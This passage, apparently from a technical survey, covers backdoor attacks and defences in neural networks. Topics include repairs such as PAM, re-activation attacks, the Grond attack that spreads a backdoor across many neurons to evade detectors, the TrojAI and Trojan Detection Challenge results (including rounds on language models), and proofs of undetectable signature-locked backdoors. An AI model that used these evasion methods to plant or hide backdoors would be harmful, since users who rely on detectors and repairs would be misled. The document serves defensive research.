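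Min and colleagues therefore designed a repair called Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) that moves the network further from the backdoored one. At each training step, PAM temporarily shifts the weights part of the way back towards the backdoored network, works out how to correct the errors there, and applies that correction to the repaired network. It uses trigger inversion to estimate what the trigger looks like. After the extra training, the average ASR was between 3.7% and 5.0% in four CIFAR-10 settings and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet. The highest ASR for any single attack was 14.3%. PAM reduced clean accuracy by at most about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and five on Tiny ImageNet.

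PAM did much better than the five existing repairs on this test, but Min and colleagues designed PAM with the test in mind. All the backdoors came from poisoned data, so the results don't show how PAM would perform against a supplier who included it in the training objective.

### Bringing a backdoor back without changing the model

An attacker usually can't retrain somebody else's model, so Min and colleagues also learned small changes to triggered images that imitate the effect of the extra training. These changes raised the ASR of repaired networks by 66 points on average and had little effect on clean networks. But designing them required a retrained copy of the repaired model. Changes designed for one repair gave an average ASR of 32.1% on networks repaired by other methods.

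Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, first measured how much of a backdoor remains after repair. They identified the neurons in the backdoored network that respond most to the trigger, then compared the activity of these neurons on triggered images across networks. Let R be the similarity between the repaired and backdoored networks in one layer, and C the similarity between a clean network and the backdoored one. The layer's score is

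(R − C) / (1 − C)

and the average over all layers is the "backdoor existence coefficient". It is 0 for the clean network and 1 for the backdoored network before repair. If R is 0.8 and C is 0.3, for example, the score is 0.71. Many repaired networks had high coefficients even though their ASR was near zero. FST's was notably high, perhaps because resetting the last layer cuts the link to the target class while earlier layers still respond to the trigger.

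Zhu and colleagues then looked for a small change to the trigger that would make it work again, using the same change for every image and limiting it to 5% of the colour range. The table gives the average ASR for seven attacks on CIFAR-10. FT-SAM trains the network further in a way that corrects unusually large weights. SAU, like I-BAU, resembles adversarial training.

| Repair | Original trigger | Changed trigger, full access to the model | Changed trigger, queries only |
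|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |
| Clean network, never backdoored | not given | 85.0% | 57.0% |

In the last row, the same method with full access reached an ASR of 85.0% on networks that had never had a backdoor, so most of the effect on CIFAR-10 could come from networks' general vulnerability to adversarial examples. Across all the repairs, the ASR averaged 93.9% with full access and 59.9% with queries only, the latter just three points above the query-only figure for clean networks.

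Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, provides better evidence that backdoors remain because it makes a surviving backdoor easier to separate from an ordinary adversarial example. With full access, the ASR was 71.0% on repaired networks and 39.8% on clean ones. With queries only, it was 40.8% on repaired networks and 14.0% on clean ones.

I-BAU seems to do best when the attacker has full access, but its low average depends on one attack, Input-Aware, for which the ASR was 21.8%, compared with an average of 95.3% for the other six. SAU did best against queries. Its ASR of 43.2% is below the figure for clean networks, which suggests that SAU makes a network harder to fool in general. That is useful to a defender, but it doesn't prove that SAU removed more of the backdoor.

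An attacker can also prepare the changed trigger on networks repaired with other methods, without querying the target. This gave an average ASR between 70% and 99.5% for five of the six repair methods. The figures for the sixth, FT-SAM, exactly match the full-access figures for I-BAU on all seven attacks, which is probably a copying error in the paper.

### Spreading a backdoor across the network

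A supplier can also prepare for the repair before handing over the model. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, observed that most attacks leave the backdoor in a few neurons that respond strongly to the trigger, which makes them easy for a repair to target. They tested 12 existing attacks on CIFAR-10, and each failed against at least one repair. Adap-Blend, for instance, hides well in the latent space, but its ASR after the FST repair was 1.2%.

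The Grond attack uses a form of defence during training. It repeatedly weakens the most suspicious neurons, so that the backdoor spreads across many neurons instead of depending on a few. Its trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 5%, Grond's attack success rate (ASR) was 98.0% and clean accuracy was 93.4%. Its ASR still averaged 91.7% across four repairs that prune neurons and 93.4% across five that retrain the network, while BadNets averaged 33.9% and 29.8% respectively. FT-SAM, the most effective repair against Grond, left an ASR of 80.1%. None of five detectors of backdoored models, including Neural Cleanse, flagged more than 5 of 20 Grond models at any of three poisoning rates.

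Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of controlling the training by using the same kind of trigger with and without the special training step on InceptionNeXt, a more recent type of network. After repair with FT-SAM, the ASR was 92.0% with the step and 2.4% without it. The low ASR without the step also helps to rule out the possibility that the trigger would fool any network because it comes from a method for making adversarial examples.

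Some existing repairs worked better on other networks. On DenseNet-121, FT-SAM reduced the ASR to 16.9% for a trigger Xu and colleagues had designed on the same type of network, and to 23.9% for one designed on ResNet-18. On VGG-16, I-BAU reduced it to 14.5% for a trigger designed on ResNet-18 but only to 76.5% for one designed on VGG-16. A supplier knows which network they are training, so the results for matching networks are more relevant.

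Xu and colleagues also tested CT, which filters training data by disrupting what a network learns about ordinary images, so that mainly the backdoor remains. At a poisoning rate of 5%, CT found 2,499 of the 2,500 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 671 clean ones. At 1%, it found only 208 of 500 and wrongly flagged 6,690 clean ones. CT also needs the training data, which the buyer of a finished model may not have.

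Finally, Xu and colleagues gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by revealing the trigger. Deleting the neurons that responded most to the trigger also reduced clean accuracy, so even this defender could not fully separate the backdoor from the ordinary task. But the inventors of an attack have little reason to search hard for a defence that stops it, and the 17 defences that Xu and colleagues tested did not include PAM. PAM moves a network further from its backdoored weights than the repairs that Min and colleagues found inadequate.

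## Competitions with hidden test models

Researchers usually choose the models for testing their own defence or attack, and can adjust settings until the results look good. A competition with hidden test models removes this choice. The organisers train many clean and backdoored models, publish some with labels and keep the rest secret. Entrants build a detector from the published models and submit the program. The organisers run it on the secret models and return a score.

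Hiding the test models makes tuning to the test harder but not impossible, because entrants learn a little about the models from each score. Suppose an entrant submits 100 detectors that all guess at random, and the test set has 100 models. Each detector should classify about 50 correctly, but the best will probably get about 62. Organisers can catch such lucky results with a second secret set, the holdout, on which they run few submissions. The lucky detector's accuracy there should drop to about 50%.

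Neither secret set tests detectors against adaptive attackers. The organisers usually train the models before they see the entrants' detectors, so the attacks are fixed in advance. A good score shows only that a detector works on new models from the same source.

### The TrojAI programme

The largest effort of this kind was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. IARPA announced it in 2019 and started it in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor). The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text models, object detection, malware detection, agents trained by trial and error and, from April 2024, large language models. The organisers ran 24 rounds for detecting backdoors, and in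 2024 they added rounds for removing them. They trained 19,264 models, about half with a backdoor.

IARPA funded several research teams to take part, but outsiders could also enter. The US standards agency NIST ran the submissions on its own machines, without a network connection. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours. In the first round, the organisers published 1,000 models and hid 200. They later published far fewer, to imitate a user who has hardly any labelled examples. In an October 2024 round on language models, they published 11 models and hid 136.

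For each model, a detector had to give the probability that it contained a backdoor. NIST first scored these answers by cross-entropy, the average over all models of

−ln(probability given to the correct answer)

A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. The target in the earlier rounds was 0.345, which a detector would reach by always giving the correct answer a probability of 71%. The best submission in each round through August 2022 beat this target, with scores between 0.160 and 0.324.

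Cross-entropy heavily penalises confident mistakes. If a detector gives a clean model a 90% probability of having a backdoor, the loss is 2.3, and at 100% the loss is infinite. Teams therefore spent time adjusting their probabilities, for example by keeping them away from 0 and 1, which didn't make the detectors any better at telling clean models from backdoored ones. The programme later switched to AUC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the models.

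Most of the successful detectors used either trigger inversion or weight analysis. According to Reese and colleagues, weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models, when there were labelled examples to learn from. Trigger inversion needed more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

### What happens when the models vary more

Detectors were already losing accuracy on more varied models in 2020. *Odyssey* (Edraki, Karim and colleagues, 2020) introduced Odysseus, a public collection of 3,460 models trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes). About half are clean. The rest contain backdoors triggered by 47 different patterns, usually at random positions, or by colour filters that change the whole image. Some backdoors have a single target class, some are all-to-all, and some mix the two.

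Edraki and colleagues tested several detectors on the CIFAR-10 part of Odysseus and on early TrojAI rounds. ULP classifies a model by its responses to a few specially optimised images. The table shows the share of models each detector classified correctly. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Detector | Odysseus, CIFAR-10 | TrojAI round 0 | TrojAI round 1 | TrojAI round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 66.8% | 65.0% | 57.7% | 57.1% |
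| ULP | 68.6% | 62.5% | 56.9% | 54.0% |
| MNTD | 92.5% | 65.1% | 57.5% | 49.0% |
| New detector by Edraki and colleagues | 98.7% | 85.0% | 83.4% | 73.0% |

ULP had an accuracy of 96.5% on models its inventors had published, which all had the same architecture and type of backdoor. Its accuracy dropped to 68.6% on more varied models, but these also classified different images, so variety may not explain the whole drop. Neural Cleanse found only 41% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models, no doubt partly because it searches for a single target class, which many of these backdoors don't have.

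The new detector looks for one small change that makes a network misclassify many images at once, which is easier to find in a backdoored network. It did best throughout, but Edraki and colleagues developed it alongside Odysseus, so the 98.7% is less informative than the TrojAI results. Its accuracy was only 61.1% in TrojAI's third round, where the organisers used adversarial training. Edraki and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of images available, five per class.

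Odysseus is not a hidden test. Anyone can download the models and adjust a detector until it works on them.

### Overfitting and over-specialisation in TrojAI

Reese and colleagues checked the TrojAI detectors for two faults. An overfitted detector has memorised the models it was trained on. An over-specialised one works on new models from its own round but not on models from other rounds.

The submissions to the February 2021 image round were checked for overfitting by running them on all the round's models, of which 1,007 were published, 288 were in the test set and 288 were in the holdout set. The first submission from the Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team did badly. The next three did very well on the published models and badly on both hidden sets. The fifth did worse on the published models but better on the hidden ones, and it beat the 0.345 target. The team would have had good reason to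 prefer one of the earlier versions if it had only had results from the published models.

The submissions that Reese and colleagues examined did not do significantly better on the test set than on the holdout, so the teams apparently learned little about the hidden models from their repeated submissions.

Over-specialisation was a bigger problem. Reese and colleagues tested detectors from each of three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from the other two. A detector by the ARM-UCSD team did well in its own round, December 2020, and badly in both others. The Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team improved over time, and some of its February 2021 detectors also did well on the August 2020 models and reasonably on the December ones.

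However, by February 2021 the team could already have studied the published models from the two earlier rounds. A defender facing a new attack has to use an older detector on newer models. No team's detectors generalised more than a little to models from later rounds. A holdout can't reveal this fault because its models come from the same round as the test set.

Moving a method to a different kind of task was even harder. Reese and colleagues conclude that a method that works on images often fails on text. The general idea might carry over, but the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt it.

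### Which models are hard to classify

Reese and colleagues also examined which properties of a model affect whether a detector classifies it correctly. They took the more accurate detectors from a round and trained a decision tree to imitate each one, using properties such as the number of classes and the type of trigger. They then estimated how much each property shifted the detector's accuracy.

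An analysis of the September 2022 round covered 96 detectors from six teams. Average accuracy was 76.2% on models with fewer than 15 classes and 86.9% on models with more. MNIST and CIFAR-10 models have ten classes, so they may be harder for this kind of detector than models with more classes, possibly because a detector that looks for an unusual class has fewer classes to compare.

Detection accuracy also depended on the type of trigger. Accuracy on backdoored models was more than 20% lower when none of the triggers was an Instagram-style filter, which changes the whole image. The type of network made little difference on average, but its effect varied widely between teams. One team's detectors classified 95.1% of ResNet-50 models correctly but only 67.2% of MobileNet v2 models.

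Some of the other findings are inconsistent. Less accurate models were harder to classify in the February 2021 round, but more accurate ones were harder in September 2022. The discussion of the February 2021 round describes backdoors as harder to detect when a high share of training images had the trigger, but the list of conclusions for the same round gives a low share. That round had about 300 models to cover some 900 million possible combinations of properties, so these results are better treated as hypotheses.

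False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Some clean models respond to triggers that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans" and point out that an attacker could exploit them too. Flagging such a model counts as a false alarm under the competition's rules, although the weakness is real.

Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team. But such combinations improved results less reliably on the holdout than on the test set.

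### Language-model rounds

In the first language-model round, in April 2024, the organisers published 12 models and hid another 12. Detectors from four teams had an AUC of 100%. This is unlikely to be luck, because if half of the hidden models had backdoors, a random ranking would have only a 1 in 924 chance of perfectly separating them from the clean ones.

But all the planted triggers in this round worked more than 95% of the time. When Reese and colleagues ran the four detectors on language models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. In the same kind of experiment on question-answering models from 2023, the typical detector's AUC fell by less than five points.

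A less reliable trigger can still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the attacker has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

The October 2024 round used models trained to follow instructions. The submitted detectors had AUCs below 60% and cross-entropy scores above 1.0, worse than the 0.69 a detector would score by always answering 50%. The organisers had planted the backdoors by fine-tuning existing models. Reese and colleagues otherwise describe this as the easier case for weight analysis, because a detector can compare the suspect model with the original. They regard backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem.

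### Rounds for removing backdoors

In the removal rounds, entrants received a model and returned a repaired version, without being told whether the original had a backdoor. NIST scored the result by "fidelity":

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

If a repair lowers the ASR from 90% to 30% and accuracy from 80% to 76%, its fidelity is 0.67 × 0.95, or 0.63. For clean models, the first factor is 1, so only the loss of accuracy counts. For language models, NIST replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

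The language-model round had 21 hidden models. The best fidelity on the leaderboard in late 2024 was 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time after that repair. The average MMLU scores on the leaderboard imply that 12 of the models had backdoors and nine were clean. A repair that changed nothing would have a fidelity of 0 on the backdoored models and 1 on the clean ones, for an average of 9/21, or 0.43, so the best entry did only slightly better than doing nothing. The entry with the lowest attack success rate, 40.5%, also reduced the MMLU score to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four answers.

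Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model is an unsolved scientific problem, and that a defender can't be certain that a repaired model is clean. In experiments by Min and colleagues, backdoors quickly returned after repair, which supports these conclusions.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, added a contest for attackers. Its organisers, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, describe it in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023). The models classified MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or GTSRB images. For the detection contest, the organisers trained 3,000 networks, half of them with backdoors, and divided them equally into published, validation and test sets.

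The attacks were variants of BadNets and Blended, modified to be harder to detect. Mazeika and colleagues started from a clean network and trained it further to learn the backdoor, with penalties that kept it similar to clean networks and stopped it from responding to the wrong trigger.

The CodaLab rules for the *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) allowed five submissions a day on the validation set from 19 July. The final ranking depended on a separate test set, which opened on 17 October, so an entrant could make up to 450 attempts on the validation set without gaining a direct advantage in the ranking. Even so, the organisers had to replace the first version of the data because of a loophole in the validation set, according to the record for *Trojan Detection Challenge Datasets* (2022).

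In the attackers' contest, each entrant trained 200 backdoored MNIST networks to given specifications, each with an attack success rate above 97%. The organisers ran three detectors on them and used the highest AUC as the score, so lower was better. Ordinary backdoors scored 94.1%, and the organisers' evasive ones scored 73.9%. The winning team scored 49.3%, and NJUST came second with 52.6%.

The scoring was flawed because entrants could gain by pushing the AUC of the two fixed detectors below 50%, even though a defender could then catch the backdoors by reversing the detectors' verdicts. The organisers retrained the third detector, MNTD, on each entrant's networks. The winning methods reduced it to chance, which, as far as Mazeika and colleagues knew, nobody had done before under these conditions.

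For the final round, the organisers used NJUST's method to train 1,000 new MNIST networks, half of them with backdoors, and asked entrants to detect which ones had backdoors. The table gives the AUC in both detection contests.

| Detector | Detection contest, four datasets | Final round, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| MNTD | 63.4% | 49.8% |
| ABS | 62.9% | 49.0% |
| Best entry | 99.98% | 100.00% |

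The best new detectors easily detected the backdoors that had defeated all three established ones. The winning team in the detection contest, Exness, trained a simple model on simple statistics of each layer's weights. Another team, IUB, reached 100% in the final round with a deep network that took the weights directly as input. Mazeika and colleagues suggest it may be hard to plant a backdoor without leaving a clear mark on the weights.

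Unlike a real user, entrants in the detection contest could learn from 250 labelled networks per dataset, which the organisers had made with the same procedure as the hidden ones. Their detectors may have learned to recognise that procedure rather than backdoors in general. TrojAI's experience with over-specialised detectors makes this a serious possibility.

A defender can also know that a network has a backdoor without knowing the trigger. In another contest, entrants had to mark where in the image the trigger patch belonged. The best entry's answers overlapped the true patches by only 28.4%, measured as a share of the area covered by either.

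*Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) reports a similar result for the 2023 edition, where the organisers had planted 1,000 triggers in a language model. Entrants knew the outputs and had to find the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that finding some input that produced the right output was much easier than recovering the planted trigger.

### Who moves last

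Of these three projects, only the Trojan Detection Challenge had attackers who targeted particular detectors. TrojAI's organisers varied the models from round to round, but Reese and colleagues acknowledge that they did only limited work on advanced attacks. They leave the study of triggers that adapt to a defence to future research.

Even in the challenge, the attackers designed their backdoors to evade three detectors chosen by the organisers, and the defenders moved last, so nobody got the chance to design a backdoor against the winning detectors. In the game that Sahabandu and colleagues simulated, whichever side retrained last gained a large advantage, so the 100% in the final round may partly reflect the order of play. That result shows that a backdoor that evades existing detectors may not evade later ones. It is unknown how the winning detectors would do against an attacker who had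 read their code.

A further round could test this by giving the winning detectors to the attackers, who could add the same weight statistics to their training objective as a penalty. The organisers would then run the unchanged detectors on the new models and, separately, let the defenders retrain them. Failed attacks would be weak evidence of robustness if few people tried. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* reports at most 18 teams in the 2022 detection contest.

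A hidden test set also loses much of its value once nobody scores submissions on it. The organisers of the 2022 challenge released all the networks but kept the validation and test labels secret. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) therefore had to use 90% of the labelled networks for training and the other 10% for testing, so the researchers controlled their own test.

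## What can be proved about backdoor defences

Experiments test particular attacks against particular defences, so a new attack or a better detector can always change the result. A proof can cover every attack or every detector of a given kind, including ones nobody has invented yet. But each proof rests on assumptions that may not match how people train and use networks.

### A backdoor locked with a digital signature

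A malicious supplier could hide a password in a model. If the lowest bits of an input match the password, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves normally. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) points out two weaknesses of this simple backdoor. Anyone who reads the model's code can find the password, and anyone who knows the password can use it on any input.

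Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, use a digital signature instead of a password. A signature scheme has a secret key and a public key. The owner of the secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the public key can check whether a signature is valid for that message. Without the secret key, forging a signature for even one new message would take an impractical amount of computing. The supplier plants the backdoor as follows:

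1. Take any trained classifier and generate a pair of keys.
2. Treat every input as a message m followed by a possible signature z.
3. Add a component that uses the public key to check whether z is a valid signature of m. If it isn't, the classifier answers as before. If it is, the component changes the answer.
4. To trigger the backdoor, compute the signature of m with the secret key and write it in place of z.

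For example, the attacker could write a 512-bit signature into the lowest bits of 512 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image and treat the rest of the image as the message. No value would change by more than 1 on a scale from 0 to 255. Ordinary images would almost never contain a valid signature, so clean accuracy would stay the same.

Each message needs its own signature, so someone who has seen many triggered images still can't make a new one. With BadNets, anyone who sees a single stamped image can copy the stamp.

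### What "undetectable" means

The proof applies to testers with limited computing power. Let h be the honest model and h̃ the backdoored one. For every test that runs in a reasonable time, the difference

| P(the test flags h̃) − P(the test flags h) |

is negligible. "Reasonable" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than any such power grows. A tester with unlimited time could simply try every possible signature, but there are 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, strings of 512 bits.

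This result applies to a tester who can only send inputs to the model and see its answers. However the tester chooses the inputs, they will not find one on which the two models differ. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

A tester who can read the model's weights might notice that part of the model checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. But they showed that further training need not remove the backdoor. Any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer and a similar size, so that gradient descent does not change its weights, whatever the training data. Training such a network on clean images would leave the backdoor in place, although the user might notice that the training had no effect.

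### Testers who can see the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also planted backdoors that stay hidden from a tester with full access to the weights and training data, but only in much simpler networks. Their main example is a method called random Fourier features, which assigns an input x to one of two classes by the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The supplier draws the vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ at random and leaves them fixed. Training only sets the weights wᵢ.

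A malicious supplier trains the network honestly but draws the vectors gᵢ from a different distribution, built around a secret vector. Adding the secret vector to any input shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign. For example, terms of 0.7, −0.2 and 0.4 become −0.7, 0.2 and −0.4, so their sum changes from 0.9 to −0.9 and the network switches to the other class.

A tester would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) to distinguish these vectors from ordinary random ones, and cryptographers believe this problem is hard even for quantum computers. But the secret vector is the same for every input, so anyone with an original input and its triggered version can find the vector by subtracting one from the other. The user can also block the attack by providing the random numbers and requiring proof that the supplier used them.

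Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result, under a different assumption, for a network whose single hidden layer is of a more common type. They describe the result as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive ordinary training. Neither network is much like ResNet-18, where training changes the weights in every layer.

Kalavasis and colleagues extend the result to any neural network, provided that suppliers normally obfuscate their networks after training. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but is very hard to understand, and an honest supplier might use it to protect trade secrets or private training data. The proof also assumes a strong form, indistinguishability obfuscation, in which no efficient test can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that behave identically. Cryptographers have proposed ways to do this,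 but Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions purely theoretical. The theorem does not cover users who accept only unobfuscated networks.

### No detector works against every attack

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who only poisons data. The detector receives a trained model and some clean examples, and must decide whether the training data was poisoned. A "universal" detector would have to do this reliably without knowing anything about the attacker or the type of data.

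A no-free-lunch theorem for backdoor detection states that if the number of possible training examples is infinite, no universal detector can guarantee a lower error rate than random guessing. Every detector fails on some combination of clean data and attack, even if it is given the whole training set and the exact distribution of the clean data.

When the number of possible examples is finite but large, a universal detector with an error rate of at most α needs a training set of at least about

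√(β × |X| × ln(1 / 2α))

examples. Here |X| is the number of possible examples, and β limits how far the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap. If β is 0, no poisoned example could have come from the clean data. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the training set would need at least 10⁹⁴² images for MNIST and 10³⁶⁹⁷ for CIFAR-10. The real training sets have 60,000 and 50,000.

An invented example helps to explain the square root. In it, every possible image is equally likely in the clean data, and the attacker draws the poisoned images at random from a secret 0.1% of them. No single image looks suspicious, because each could also have come from the clean data. The only sign of poison is that images repeat sooner than they would in clean data, and the number of poisoned images needed to see any repeats is roughly the square root of the number of images in the secret set.

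Pichler and colleagues also show how an attacker can exploit a particular detector. Their data consists of points in a plane, divided into two classes, and the detector uses only the points' positions along one direction. The attacker moves the poisoned points and swaps their labels so that nothing changes along that direction. With a poisoning rate of 50% in a set of 150 points, the detector's statistical test did not detect the poisoning (p = 0.24), but the boundary between the two classes had moved.

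The theorem has several exceptions:

- **Poisoned examples that could not be clean.** The BadNets trigger on MNIST comes close to this case, because Gu and colleagues had checked that the corner they used was always dark in ordinary images. A detector that knew this could recognise a stamped digit immediately.
- **Very few possible examples.** For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the minimum is only about ten examples. A separate theorem guarantees that a detector exists when the number of possible examples is small enough for the size of the training set.
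- **A restricted family of data and attacks.** In some families, a detector can learn from clean examples to recognise data from a different source. With enough clean examples, it then does almost as well as one that knows both the clean and the poisoned distributions.

### Why ordinary poisoning may still be detectable

Neither of these limits shows that ordinary poisoning is undetectable. In the proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker builds the model or chooses the random numbers used in training. An attacker who can only poison data cannot install a signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues write that backdoors planted by poisoning would probably be detectable, because of filters like Spectral Signatures. The adaptive attacks of Qi and colleagues got past such filters, but the poisoned images still differed from the clean ones in the latent space.

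The theorem by Pichler and colleagues covers poisoned data, but it doesn't show that any one attack defeats every detector. The attack that defeats one detector may be easy for another to catch, and it may require clean data that looks nothing like photographs. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific settings, and conclude that designers have to make assumptions about the attacker or the data.

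### A game that the defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. The defender doesn't have to judge a model as a whole, only whether one particular input activates a backdoor. They define this as a game about a class of functions, such as all the functions that a certain type of model can compute:

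1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance selects one input x* from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with a probability of 50%, and has to say which.

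The attacker knows the defender's strategy, so the game covers adaptive attackers. But the trigger x* is random, and the attacker must choose f before seeing it. Without this rule, some defences would be impossible. Suppose every function in the class returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew x* in advance could choose an f that returns 1 on x* and an f* that returns 1 somewhere else. In both cases the defender would see a function with one special input, along with a different input that isn't special, and couldn't tell the two cases apart.

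This rule also limits how far the results apply to attacks like BadNets, where the attacker picks the trigger. A supplier who wants one particular person's application to pass chooses the input in advance too.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time exactly when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of labels.

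The defender wins by labelling random inputs with the suspect function, learning a new function from these examples, and comparing the two functions' answers on the suspicious input. They repeat this with new random inputs and take a majority vote. Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and the backdoor changes one answer in 100,000. If each round uses about 20,000 random inputs, there is at most a 20% chance that any of them has a changed answer, so most rounds learn the function without the backdoor. With enough rounds, the defender's overall error rate is at most about 3 × 10 / 20,000, or 0.15%.

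This strategy can take too long to compute. But if an algorithm can learn every function in the class efficiently from random examples, the defender can win efficiently. The reverse doesn't hold in general, so defending can be easier than learning. For the class of all Boolean circuits of moderate size, Christiano and colleagues show that no efficient defence exists if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker can then hide a single changed answer in an obfuscated circuit.

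Decision trees allow a simple defence. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and ends at a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after d tests receives a share 2⁻ᵈ of them. A backdoor that changes very few answers therefore needs a deep leaf, and the defender can reject any input that reaches one.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor changes at most a fraction 2⁻⁴⁰ of the answers. If x* reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one, the two trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. These inputs make up at least 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of all inputs, so a + b must be at least 40, and one of the two leaves is at depth 20 or more. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in the original tree with probability at most 1,000 × 2⁻²⁰, or 0.1%, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in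 the backdoored tree. The defender only has to run the tree once and count the questions. No comparable quantity is known for image classifiers.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

For some problems much simpler than image classification, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can remove any backdoor, even one that nobody can detect.

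The simplest case is a model that predicts a number, where the true value is close to a linear function of the input. To estimate the value at an input x*, a user runs the model on two random points on a straight line through x* and extrapolates. This avoids relying on the model's prediction at x*, which an attacker may have tampered with. If the model predicts 13 at a distance of 3 from x* and 17 at a distance of 5, the value rises by 2 per unit of distance, so the value at x* should be 7, even if the attacker has made the model predict 100 there.

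This works because each of the two points, taken separately, is an ordinary random input, so a model that is accurate on nearly all inputs will probably be right on both. The user can also repeat the procedure and take the median. Picking the points evenly along the line would put too many of them close to x*, where the attacker may have changed all the answers.

The method needs no labelled examples, and the number of questions doesn't depend on n, the count of numbers in an input. Learning a linear function from scratch takes at least about n examples. But extrapolation magnifies the model's small errors by a factor proportional to n. A refined version reduces this growth if the noise in the true labels is harmless.

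Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the idea to polynomials, where the errors grow much faster. They also show how to repair a whole model when the true labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, which is a sum of a few simple patterns, each with a substantial weight. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions of only a few inputs. The defender queries the model to find the patterns that matter, then estimates their weights from fresh, clean data. The backdoor can't affect the result, because any model accurate enough to be useful must contain the same main patterns.

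These proofs make no assumption about how the attacker built the model. The user has to check the model's average accuracy, which takes only a modest number of test examples. The proofs also require the true labels to follow a known kind of rule, which is the obstacle for CIFAR-10, because no known formula can determine whether a picture shows a cat from the labels of two other random pictures.

A more general method is to average the model's answers on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that this neutralises triggers much smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that a malicious supplier can corrupt the model's answers on all the inputs near x*, so their average is wrong too.

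### Certificates from a majority vote

A defender can also prove that a limited amount of poisoned data could not have changed a particular prediction, without determining whether there is a backdoor. This proof, called a certificate, covers every attack within the limit, including adaptive ones. It therefore gives an upper bound on the harm the worst such attack can do, while a benchmark can give only a lower bound.

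Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, get certificates by training many networks on separate parts of the data:

1. Divide the training set into k parts by a fixed rule that looks only at the example itself. For images, they add up the pixel values and use the remainder after dividing by k.
2. Train one network on each part, with fixed random seeds and the images in a fixed order, so that the same data always produces the same network.
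3. Let the k networks vote on each test image.

Adding or removing one training image changes only one part, so it changes only one network and at most one vote. Let n₁ be the number of votes for the winning class and n₂ the number for the runner-up. In the worst case, each change to the training set moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up. After ρ changes, the winner has n₁ − ρ votes and the runner-up has n₂ + ρ. The winner is still ahead as long as

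n₁ − ρ > n₂ + ρ, which means ρ < (n₁ − n₂) / 2

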